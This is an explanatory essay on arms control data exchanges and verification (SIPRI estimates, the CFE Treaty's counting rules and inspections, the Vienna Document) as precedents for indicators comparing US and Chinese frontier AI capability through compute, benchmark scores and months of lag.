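# Arms control data exchanges and SIPRI-style registers as precedents for AI indicators

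## What a shared military number is, and what an AI indicator would be

In an arms control data exchange, states give one another figures for their own weapons, troops and bases, usually on fixed dates and in a common format. Registers and outside estimates serve a similar purpose where no such exchange exists or where few people trust it. The best known come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that publishes figures for military spending and arms transfers worldwide.

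Efforts to share military data start from the problem that rival states suspect each other of hiding strength and don't believe each other's published figures. This suspicion does damage even when it is wrong. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon of arms control terms (Tulliu and Schmalberger 2003), describes an arms race as hostile countries continually adding to their forces in response to a "perceived growth" in each other's preparations. A government that overestimates its rival will arm against weapons that do not exist, and the rival will then see a real buildup.

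The United States and China now have much the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) reported that, by DeepSeek's own test results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

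A second dispute followed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). When American and British government testers measured its skill at cyberattack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). This is a narrow basis for judging a whole model, because Kimi K3's score came from a single test of 41 tasks, and CAISI labelled the comparison preliminary.

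The distrust goes beyond scores. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had argued in July that the American lead is larger when models still inside the laboratories are counted, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). So American officials mostly suspect that Chinese figures overstate China's strength, whereas the classic fear is that a rival is hiding its strength. But an official in Beijing who believes Sacks has good reason for the classic fear, since the public American scores would leave out the strongest American models.

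### Four ways a public number arises

A declaration is a state's own statement of what it holds, spends or transfers. Some public numbers are declarations and some are other people's guesses, and it matters a good deal who supplies the figure and who can check it. There are four main arrangements:

- A declaration that two sides exchange and inspect. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments swapped a full database every six months, and American inspectors could count the warheads on randomly selected Russian missiles, according to *Chapter 7 Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015).
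- A voluntary declaration, which nobody inspects. States report their arms imports and exports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in this way.
- An independent estimate, from a body outside the governments concerned. By the method in SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, China's military spending comes to around 1.4 times its official defence budget in most years.
- A unilateral assessment, in which one government publishes its own account of a rival's strength. The Pentagon does this every year for China's armed forces.

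An independent estimate and a unilateral assessment can look alike because neither needs the consent of the state in question, but their weaknesses differ. Private organisations can publish their estimates quickly and without diplomatic caution, but they rely almost entirely on open sources, so their information may be wrong or incomplete. A government may also have spies and satellites, but it has a stake in what its own assessment finds.

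Estimates depend partly on declarations. SIPRI treats official data as accurate unless it has convincing information to the contrary, and it makes no estimate for a country that releases no data.

The AI disputes of 2026 fit this scheme, except that neither included a declaration the other side could inspect. DeepSeek's test results were a voluntary declaration, though by a company rather than a state. CAISI's eight-month figure was a unilateral assessment.

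### Inputs, stocks and capability

Numbers about strength also differ in what they measure, and people often quote one sort as though it were another.

| What the number measures | In military affairs | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what goes in | Money, troops | Money, chips, computing power |
| Stock: what a country has | Tanks, aircraft, warheads | Models |
| Capability: what it can do | How a force would perform in war | How well a model performs tasks |

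SIPRI describes military spending, its best-known series, as an input measure with no direct relation to military capability, and says a change in the trend is at most a sign that the forces themselves may have changed. A treaty count of tanks measures a stock. Defence planners want to know capability, which is the hardest of these to put in a table because it depends on training, geography, supply and plans.

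AI figures show the same slippage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites all three sorts from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. American private investment of $285.9 billion is an input, the count of 50 American models against 30 Chinese ones is a stock, and the 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' best models measures capability. A reader who saw only the capability gap would think the contest nearly even, although the other two figures make it look lopsided.

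Inputs such as computing power can be a very poor guide to what a model can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, little more than 1 percent as many. Yet the DeepSeek model scored about 142 on Epoch's index of capability, which combines many tests, and Grok 3 scored about 139. The margins of error overlap slightly, and the DeepSeek version came out three months later, but nobody could have predicted those scores from the computing power. A count of China's chips would instead overstate what the country can do with them. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy for telecommunications, told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that China had built a great deal of computing capacity but had not yet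 made all of it easy for developers to use, partly because Chinese chips run on incompatible software.

### Declaring and checking

Arms control has its own terms for exchanging and testing figures. Usage varies between treaties, according to UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), the verification handbook that accompanies Tulliu and Schmalberger's lexicon, but the main distinctions are clear enough.

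Declarations usually begin with a baseline. If a state declares 35,000 troops and has promised to cut them by 10 percent a year, its next yearly declaration should give 31,500. In a data exchange, states agree to swap such declarations regularly, with each side giving the same kind of information at the same time.

Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring state does not fully control. Some of this evidence comes from inspectors on the ground. A state can gather more through national technical means, which are its own satellites and sensors. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that for some of the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, the parties used only satellites and, presumably, spies. Satellite monitoring can also involve some cooperation. The two START treaties of the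 1990s required each side, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos so that the other side could use satellites to count what was inside.

A count also needs a counting rule, an agreed definition of what makes one item and of where and when it counts. Baker explains that "deployed" in nuclear treaties usually means ready to launch, so a warhead on a usable missile counts but one in a warehouse may not. Without that rule, two honest governments could look at the same arsenal and publish different totals.

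Baker argues that declarations help even when a state is prepared to lie, because they force it to lie in detail. Suppose Russia declared only a national total of long-range missiles. To disprove it, the United States would have to know about many of Russia's missile sites. If Russia declared the number at each base, a visit to one base could expose the lie.

Each party to an arms control treaty wants to inspect the other closely but must normally accept equally close inspection itself, so negotiators spend much of their effort on limiting what inspectors learn by accident. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the missile inside, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal its design. Complete certainty is unattainable, so UNIDIR's standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time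 to act on it.

Some data exchanges are confidence-building measures, which make military activity more predictable without limiting the forces each state may keep. *Military confidence building measures*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives their purpose as preventing misperception and miscalculation. UNODA's *Repository of Military Confidence-Building Measures* includes exchanges of information on personnel, major weapons and the location of units. These measures are a closer model for AI indicators than exchanges tied to limits, since a government could publish or accept an indicator without agreeing to restrain its developers.

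### What an AI indicator could measure

An AI indicator is a published, repeated measure meant to show how much frontier AI capability a country has. There are three obvious candidates.

One possible indicator is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run models. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, and they convert different chips into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Compute is physical, so it should be easier to count than capability, but companies often keep the figures private. Epoch AI lists the training compute of many leading American models as "unknown", while for several Chinese models, which anyone can download, it gives a figure marked "confident" or "likely".

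Test scores come closer to measuring capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a country's indicator could be the score of its best model. CAISI combines several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives each model a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On that scale, GPT-5.5 should solve a task more than nine times in ten if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

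The single number depends on which tests go into it. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private test that CAISI built, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not choose them to get a particular result. Keeping the test private stops developers from training models on its questions, but it also means that nobody in China can rerun it to check the score.

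SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a comparison of 447 models, shows how much room this leaves. The gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric. Developers' own scores were about 5 percentage points too high on average, as large as most of the disputed gap, and this overstatement did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. It is therefore reasonable for Washington to distrust Chinese self-reporting, but it should distrust self-reporting by American companies as well.

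The third candidate is lag in months. One takes the rival's best model, finds the earliest model at home that performed about as well, and counts the months between the two release dates. Anyone can follow the result, which is probably why politicians like it. Its apparent simplicity hides several counting rules:

- Which models count as the rival's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. When it compares open-weight models, the downloadable kind, with closed ones, the average since January 2026 is four months.
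- Which skills count. In cyber tasks alone, Britain's AI Security Institute put recent open models four to seven months behind, down from six to 10 through most of 2025, as Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465*.
- Whether unreleased models count. So far they do not, and this is the omission that Sacks pointed to.

An estimated lag can also go out of date very fast. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-12-month lag until Kimi K3 beat leading American models in one ranking of coding skill.

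### Whether a rival would use it

A number is useful between rivals if a rival who dislikes it would still use it, which is a stricter test than accuracy. The rival might plan by it, quote it in a negotiation, or dispute one entry while accepting the rest of the table. The same test applies to a treaty's tank count, SIPRI's figure for Chinese military spending, and an AI indicator such as a lag of eight months.

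The AI figures of 2026 do poorly by this test, because each side quoted the ones that suited it. In October China Daily, a state newspaper, cited a gap of around 3 percent from Bloomberg Intelligence and 2.7 percent from Stanford, and a Tsinghua University dean's estimate that China was two to three months behind. It did not mention CAISI's estimate of eight months. In Washington, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's work on Kimi K3, which showed the United States ahead.

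The Chinese article still has some value as evidence. Its two percentages came from American publishers, so an American origin alone does not make a figure unacceptable in Beijing, and it also quoted Chinese experts on weaknesses in reasoning, chips and original research. But the evidence includes no case of either government relying on a figure that embarrasses it. To rely on such a figure, a government would need to know how the other side arrived at it and have some way of showing if it was wrong.

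## The CFE Treaty and counts that rivals could inspect

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) let rival governments see how the other side had arrived at its figures for tanks, guns and aircraft, and send inspectors to show where those figures were wrong. Twenty-two states, all members of NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, signed it in Paris in November 1990. The two alliances had already spent 15 years in talks that stalled largely over how large the Eastern armies in Central Europe were.

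### The troop count that nobody could settle

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in October 1973 and covered both German states, the Benelux countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Neither alliance expected quick results. Brady (1981) explains in *Negotiating European Security* that the East took part so that the West would attend a wider conference on European security. The Nixon administration wanted the talks as an argument against senators who were pressing it to bring American troops home.

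NATO proposed that each alliance reduce its ground forces to about 700,000 troops, so the size of each side's cut depended on how many troops it already had. The East gave no figure until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. The East would have had to cut 105,000 troops by its own figure and more than 260,000 by the Western one. NATO would have had to cut 91,000, which implies that it had about 791,000. If the Eastern figure was right, the two sides were already nearly equal.

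Brady suspects that the gap came from different counting rules. The West counted everyone in army uniform, while the East counted only people who did work that normally belongs to ground forces. In 1978 both sides broke their totals down further and found that they disagreed most about Soviet and Polish troops. Western negotiators then asked for figures for each division. The East refused, arguing that the West was using the dispute to learn how the Pact had organised its armies and could not promise that more detail would settle the dispute. Both sides updated their data in 1980, but the gap was still about 150,000.

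The Western estimate was also shaky. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, two members of the National Security Council staff warned Henry Kissinger that the American data were "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000 and possibly 120,000 more Soviet ground troops than it had counted before, according to an *Editorial Note* in the published American records of the talks. That revision was not much smaller than the whole disputed gap between the Western and Eastern counts. The cover note to the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* also mentions limits on the agency's ability to detect cheating on a future treaty and, "more important", to prove it.

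Even with an agreed headcount, the talks might have failed, because the two sides also disagreed about inspections and about whether West Germany should have its own ceiling. Bluth, who worked from newly opened archives, found that the Eastern side tried to keep its advantages while limiting West German strength. The talks ended without a treaty in February 1989.

### Two tank counts for one continent

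By then the alliances had started to argue in public. NATO published its count of both sides' forces in November 1988, and the Warsaw Pact replied with its own in January 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* printed the two together:

| | Pact forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, NATO's count | Pact forces, Pact's count | NATO forces, Pact's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
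| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 |
| Helicopters | 3,700 | 2,419 | 2,785 | 5,270 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 44,200 | 18,240 | 11,465 | 18,070 |
| Personnel | 3,090,000 | 2,213,593 | 3,573,100 | 3,660,230 |

The Pact admitted to having more tanks than NATO had attributed to it, but it also counted nearly twice as many NATO tanks as NATO had. The Eastern advantage in tanks was therefore 1.9 to 1 by the Pact's count, compared with 3.1 to 1 by NATO's. Pact ministers took their whole table as proof of "rough parity", while NATO took its own as proof of overwhelming Eastern superiority.

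Much of the difference came from counting rules. The Pact included light tanks, which NATO put in another category. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* records that NATO left out land weapons in storage because it said it could not count the Pact's. The rule applied to both sides, but it left the large reserves of equipment that the United States kept in European depots out of the Western total. A third count, by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, gave NATO 22,200 tanks.

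Artillery shows the effect even more clearly. NATO counted pieces of 100 millimetres calibre or more, while the Pact counted guns from 75 millimetres and mortars from 50, according to *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), a SIPRI study by a Soviet and a Canadian researcher. NATO had far more of the smaller guns, so the lower threshold cut the Eastern advantage from 3:1 to 1.25:1. The Pact's personnel count included sailors and airmen, and NATO had about twice as many sailors as the Pact in and around Europe.

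Each side chose rules that suited its case without necessarily inventing the numbers. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, privately told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO and an advantage in artillery of about 1.2 to 1. Six months later, the Pact published figures showing 28,780 more tanks and almost exactly the same artillery ratio. Yazov said the figures had to be exact because Western intelligence already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He argued that an understatement would expose the Pact as a liar, and that inspectors would catch an overstatement on the spot. "We can no longer hide anything," he said, according to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988). He added that once the ministers agreed on exactness, they could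 decide what to put into storage. An accurate declaration could therefore describe a force that its owner had rearranged beforehand, a problem that recurred in 1990.

By 1989, Koulik and Kokoski report, officials were acknowledging in private that the two tables did not differ much after allowing for the counting rules. But at the end of that year, Air Force Magazine's *We Say/They Say* (1989) still called the discrepancy a major obstacle to any discussion of cuts. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had warned in January that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". NATO, which had insisted on an agreed starting figure in the MBFR talks, now wanted both sides to settle what they would limit and how they would check it, and then to produce the data under those rules.

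### Five categories and their definitions

The new negotiations began in March 1989 and took 20 months. They covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, an area of more than six million square kilometres. The treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances on five kinds of equipment that an army would need for a surprise attack: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It left out troop limits, which states agreed on separately in 1992.

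| | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO's declared holdings | Pact's declared holdings | Soviet share of Pact holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 | 20,725 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 | 29,890 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 | 13,938 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 | 6,611 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 | 1,481 |

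The holdings are those states declared for November 1990, as corrected by February 1991. NATO's column includes the weapons Germany inherited from East Germany at unification. The treaty limited any single state to roughly a third of the equipment it allowed in Europe, which meant 13,300 tanks. It also set lower limits for nested zones around the old border between the alliances, and separate limits for the northern and southern flanks, so that neither side could mass its whole allowance in one place.

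Negotiators wrote the definitions with inspectors in mind. The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. An inspector can check most of that with a tape measure and a reference book. The treaty counts artillery only if its calibre is at least 100 millimetres. Colonel William Megill, a Canadian military adviser, explained that inspectors could not go everywhere looking for every 81-millimetre piece. Some NATO states wanted to include the Mi-26, a large Soviet transport helicopter. They gave way partly because it was kept at bases all over European Russia that held nothing else of interest, and inspectors would have had to cover each of those bases.

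The negotiators also listed the types of weapon that fell under each definition, including 24 types of tank and about 100 types of artillery piece, and states had to supply photographs. This settled most arguments in advance, but some vehicles were still hard to classify. The Soviet MT-LB, a light armoured carrier, can move a squad of infantry or tow a gun. States agreed that an MT-LB would no longer count as a troop carrier if its owner removed the left-hand seats and welded in an ammunition rack at six or more points. They still disagreed about how many existing MT-LBs qualified, and a Soviet diplomat put the number at 12,800.

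The agreed rules also produced a new tank total for NATO. They put light tanks in a separate category, as NATO had done, but included tanks in storage. Congressional Budget Office figures, which appear in the same record as *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*, a speech by the chief American negotiator, Woolsey, imply that NATO declared a little under 23,000 tanks, excluding East Germany's. That is about 6,000 more than NATO's 1988 count and nearly 8,000 fewer than the Pact's count. The total is close to the London institute's figure, although the United States had meanwhile given some of its tanks to Egypt and other countries. A later section discusses how far such totals measured military strength.

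### The information exchange

Every state had to send its data to all the others when it signed, again 30 days after the treaty entered into force, and then each 15 December. A protocol and a long annex fixed the format. Each state reported its totals in each category and the structure of its land, air and air defence forces. For each unit in that structure, it gave the location and the number and type of weapons held. Between exchanges, it notified the others when it changed a unit's organisation, brought equipment into service or moved equipment into or out of Europe.

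The East had refused to give this detail in the MBFR talks. NATO asked for data down to the battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The Pact offered data down to the regiment, one level up, because its armies kept their records at that level. The treaty mostly uses the regiment or its Western equivalent, the brigade, as its reporting level. Koulik and Kokoski note that some called the combination of unit, place and equipment "battle intelligence".

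This kind of detail is harder to fake than a national total, for the reason Baker gave about missile bases. Soviet regiments also had standard sets of equipment, so an analyst could compare each entry with what a regiment of that type should have.

States exchanged this information to inform each other, not the public. No one could publish an inspection's findings without the inspecting state's consent, and states discussed disputes in closed meetings. Koulik and Kokoski took several of their tables from specialist newsletters.

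### Who may inspect what

The treaty's unit of inspection is the "object of verification". In most cases this is a regiment, brigade or air wing that holds limited equipment, but it can also be a storage depot, a repair unit, a training establishment or an airfield. A military base may contain several of them. States declared their objects of verification in the data exchange, and the number each declared determined how many inspections it had to accept:

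| Period | Inspections of declared objects | Challenge inspections elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% of objects | 15% of that number |
| Rest of the 40 months of reductions | 10% of objects a year | 15% of that number |
| Next 120 days | 20% of objects | 15% of that number |
| From then on | 15% of objects a year | 23% of that number |

The Soviet Union declared 910 objects in February 1991. It would therefore have had to admit 182 inspections of declared objects in the first 120 days, and about 27 challenge inspections of other places where a rival suspected hidden equipment. A state could refuse a challenge inspection, but it had to admit inspectors who came to visit a declared object or watch it destroy weapons. There was no limit on the number of visits to watch weapons being destroyed.

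NATO proposed basing the number of inspections on a country's area and the amount of equipment there, which by one estimate would have meant 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. The Warsaw Pact preferred to count military units and installations, and the treaty largely adopted that approach. The weakness of the Pact's formula is that each state reports the count that determines how many inspections it must accept.

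Disputes went to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing committee of all the parties in Vienna that worked by consensus. The group could agree on what an ambiguous rule meant, change technical procedures and keep governments talking, but it had no power to find a state guilty. The treaty required two sessions a year of up to four weeks each, but according to *The CFE Treaty*, a chapter in a history of the inspections, the group met almost continually.

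### The weapons beyond the Urals

The system's hardest test came the day before the signing ceremony, when the states exchanged declarations and the Soviet figures were far lower than Western governments had expected. Some NATO officials believed that up to 40,000 weapons were missing.

Most of them had gone east of the Urals. In the months before signature, the Soviet army had moved a great deal of equipment there, where the treaty's ceilings, declarations and inspections did not apply. Shevardnadze accounted for 20,000 tanks in a letter to the American secretary of state, James Baker. He wrote that the army had destroyed, converted or exported 4,000 of them, intended to destroy or convert another 8,000, and was sending 8,000 to the Far East to replace older tanks. None of this violated the treaty, but Koulik and Kokoski estimate that it halved the number of weapons the Pact would have to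 destroy, from an expected 100,000. American generals had done something similar on a smaller scale with the tanks that went to Egypt.

American officials had several theories about the apparent shortfall in the Soviet declaration. The Soviet government might have lied to gain time for further shipments, or local commanders might have reported trains as departed when they were still in the yard. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, leaned towards bad management as the explanation. Then American intelligence revised its figures. The Congressional Budget Office attributed the dispute to American agencies failing to keep track of what had moved. Three months after the signature, the two sides' counts differed by less than 2,000 to 3,000 weapons. An error in the American estimate had accounted for more than nine-tenths of the largest suspected shortfall.

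This happened before any inspector had visited a Soviet regiment. It was possible because the Soviet side had supplied entries specific enough to compare with satellite pictures, and the Americans were willing to correct themselves. Germany and several other Western countries also corrected what an American official called "gross mistakes" in their own data.

The fall in objects of verification was harder to judge. Western governments had expected the Soviet Union to declare 1,500 to 1,600, but the first list had 895. At 20 percent, this cut the opening round from about 300 inspections to 179. Soviet officials explained that:

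- 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe had already lost all their equipment, and both sides had agreed not to count them.
- Withdrawals from Eastern Europe had removed 80 more sites.
- The army had taken limited equipment away from its chemical and communications units, which eliminated another 360.

Adding these to the 895 gives 1,455, so the explanations, if true, account for most of the gap. They also mean that a government could avoid many inspections by moving a few vehicles out of a unit. NATO experts also complained that the Soviet Union counted each large base as one site where NATO would have listed several. After corrections in February, the Soviet total rose to 910, the starting figure for the quotas.

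A dispute over whether to count equipment whose location everyone knew held up ratification. The Soviet army had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the navy as "coastal defence" units. Moscow argued that their tanks did not count because the negotiations had never covered naval forces. Together with other transfers to the marines, the rocket forces and civil defence, this affected 5,457 items. Every other party rejected the Soviet reading because it would have let any state escape the ceilings by renaming its divisions. The American government said it would not send the treaty to the Senate until Moscow gave way.

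Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, reached a settlement in Lisbon on 1 June 1991. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet Union promised to reduce its holdings by 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, the same numbers its coastal and marine units had. It accepted that in future all such equipment on land would count, whichever service owned it. The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 troop carriers.

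The Soviet Union made a separate political promise about its weapons beyond the Urals. It would destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles there, and would not store the equipment in sets from which it could quickly form new units. NATO had no right to send inspectors, so it would have to check by satellite. Russia, which took over the promise, had fulfilled only about a third of it by the deadline at the end of 1995, as Wallner (1997) reports in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*. Russia blamed the cost. In 1996 the other parties gave it until 2000 and agreed that, under certain conditions, leaving vehicles outdoors with their hoods up until they decayed would count as destruction.

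### What the inspectors could establish

The treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose successor states divided the Soviet limits among themselves in May 1992. States began to apply the treaty that July and had 40 months to get down to their limits. They cut tanks apart, blew them up, or rebuilt them as bulldozers and fire engines, while foreign inspectors noted the serial numbers.

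By November 1995, according to *The CFE Treaty*, national teams had carried out more than 2,500 inspections, with disputes in fewer than 50, and the parties had disposed of 50,170 weapons. Wallner, using German government figures, gives 2,351 inspections and 47,424 weapons for the same period. Even for such an exact treaty, the counts differ slightly by source, and in the early years no central register covered every inspection. Later totals are higher because states kept reducing their weapons. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, counts more than 72,000 items and over 5,500 inspections in 20 years. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, finds estimates from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the period. Not all these weapons were destroyed, since a state could also meet its obligations by exporting some of them, and Germany gave or sold a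 substantial part of its surplus to NATO allies.

On a visit, inspectors could check whether one unit had the equipment that its government had declared for that day. Wallner concludes that most of the data passed these checks. The inspection quotas allowed enough visits to give reasonable evidence about a whole army. Suppose a state had falsified the entries for ten of its regiments, and inspectors visited 20 percent of its units at random. The chance that they would visit at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If the state had falsified only one entry, the chance would be 20 percent. The system was therefore poor at catching a few extra tanks but good at deterring fraud large enough to matter, which is what most governments wanted from it. Koulik and Kokoski point out that some vehicles are always on their way to exercises or repair shops, so even the inspected army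 might not know its exact total on a given day. Aircraft were even harder to count, because they could leave before the inspectors arrived, and the negotiators had rejected grounding them all during a count.

Inspectors had no access to weapons factories or to anything east of the Urals. They also could not work safely in the parts of the Caucasus at war, where Armenia and Azerbaijan were gaining and losing equipment in battle. Four Eastern states never carried out an inspection, and on average the Eastern states received more than twice as many inspections as they conducted. The treaty's promise of mutual checking was rather theoretical for the Eastern states until NATO began taking their officers along as guest inspectors in 1993 and opened its database to them in 1994.

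Inspectors also had no way to decide whether a tank they found should count. Russia's limits on the northern and southern flanks allowed it only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units across more than half of its European territory. Moscow found this intolerable once the war in Chechnya began in 1994. In the next data exchange, Wallner writes, Russia made its flank holdings look almost 50 percent better than they were. It labelled several hundred weapons as due for removal from the area, a category the treaty did not contain, and left out weapons belonging to the marines, the coast guard and a paratroop regiment. The other states could see what Russia was doing. On 17 November 1995 they agreed to describe it as a technical violation, and in May 1996 they made the flank zone smaller. In return, Russia accepted ten additional inspections a year and more frequent reports on the zone.

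### Suspension and withdrawal

The flank agreement did not address the larger problem that the treaty balanced two alliances, one of which had ceased to exist in 1991. When former Warsaw Pact members prepared to join NATO, the parties negotiated an adapted treaty with a ceiling for each country, and signed it in Istanbul in 1999. At the same meeting, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and Georgia. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had done so, Russia insisted that the two matters were unrelated, and the treaty never came into force.

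In July 2007 President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia stopped sending detailed data and notifications and no longer admitted inspectors. As a sign of "good will" it offered to go on reporting its total holdings. The other parties would have had no agreed means of checking those totals, much as NATO had no agreed means of checking the Eastern figure in 1976.

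NATO members kept meeting their obligations to Russia for almost four years. In November 2011 they stopped sending Russia their data and accepting its inspectors, though they continued to carry out the treaty with all the other parties. Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. Putin signed a law denouncing the treaty on 29 May 2023, 15 months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. The same day NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary".

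According to Graef, Russia gave three reasons in its notice of withdrawal: NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of conventional arms, presumably to Ukraine. It did not accuse any party of falsifying data. Both sides could use the figures from the exchange, and the parties managed to repair the rules when they no longer fitted, for as long as they wanted an agreed balance in Europe. Graef argues that the treaty became less and less relevant once Russia and the West could not agree on Russia's place in Europe. Accurate counts could not settle that disagreement, and by 2023 several governments near the fighting had come to see openness about their forces as a disadvantage.

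Poland suspended the treaty at once, the United States after 30 days and Germany only in April 2024. Several NATO members said they would continue inspecting like-minded partners outside the treaty, mainly to keep their inspectors in practice.

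## The Vienna Document and yearly exchanges without limits on forces

While Russia was in dispute with NATO over the CFE Treaty's ceilings, it also belonged to a second European data exchange, the Vienna Document, which sets no limits on forces. According to the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a meeting in Vienna that ended in 1989 set up two negotiations. One led to the CFE Treaty, and the other, on confidence-building measures, produced the first Vienna Document in 1990.

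The current version of the Vienna Document dates from 2011. It is politically binding, meaning governments have promised to follow it but no parliament had to ratify it. A state may own any number of tanks but must report them to the other participants. The closest the document comes to limiting forces is a rule that no state may hold more than one exercise of over 40,000 troops in three years, with looser limits on smaller exercises.

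### What states tell one another

By 15 December each year, every state sends the others an account of its land and air forces as they will stand on 1 January. Under the 2011 text, this must include:

- the chain of command down to the brigade or regiment, with each unit's normal peacetime location and authorised number of personnel
- the major weapons each unit holds, such as tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, helicopters and combat aircraft
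- plans for deploying major weapons in the coming year

States report their defence policy and military budgets separately.

The yearly figures give each unit's peacetime location and authorised personnel, which is the number of people it is supposed to have. An entry could therefore be correct even if the regiment was at half strength or had spent the winter near another country's border.

Other rules therefore cover movement. A state must normally give 42 days' notice of a large exercise or a large new concentration of troops, and above a higher threshold it must invite observers. Reaching any one of the figures is enough. Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, gives them as follows:

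| | Notice required | Observers required |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

An earlier agreement in 1986 had required notice only of military activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a draft resolution to lower the thresholds again so that the Vienna Document would fit modern warfare.

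States can check on one another in two ways. In an inspection, a foreign team spends up to 48 hours in a chosen area looking for military activity that the host should have announced. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. In an evaluation visit, foreign officers go to a single unit and compare it with its entry in the exchange. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15.

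These quotas are small. If an army with 900 units had falsified ten entries, 15 random visits would have about a 15 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. Visiting a fifth of all units, as in the CFE Treaty's opening round, would raise that chance to 89 percent. But a state has less reason to falsify its entries when no limit on its forces depends on them.

### Exercises just under the line

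A threshold gives governments a reason to stay below it. An exercise of 36,000 troops requires both notice and observers. If a government counts it as three exercises of 12,000, it must give notice but need not invite observers, and if it counts it as five exercises of 7,200, it need not do either. The 2011 text also makes an exception for snap exercises, which are held without advance warning to the troops involved. A government may announce these when they begin, and it need not invite observers unless they last more than 72 hours.

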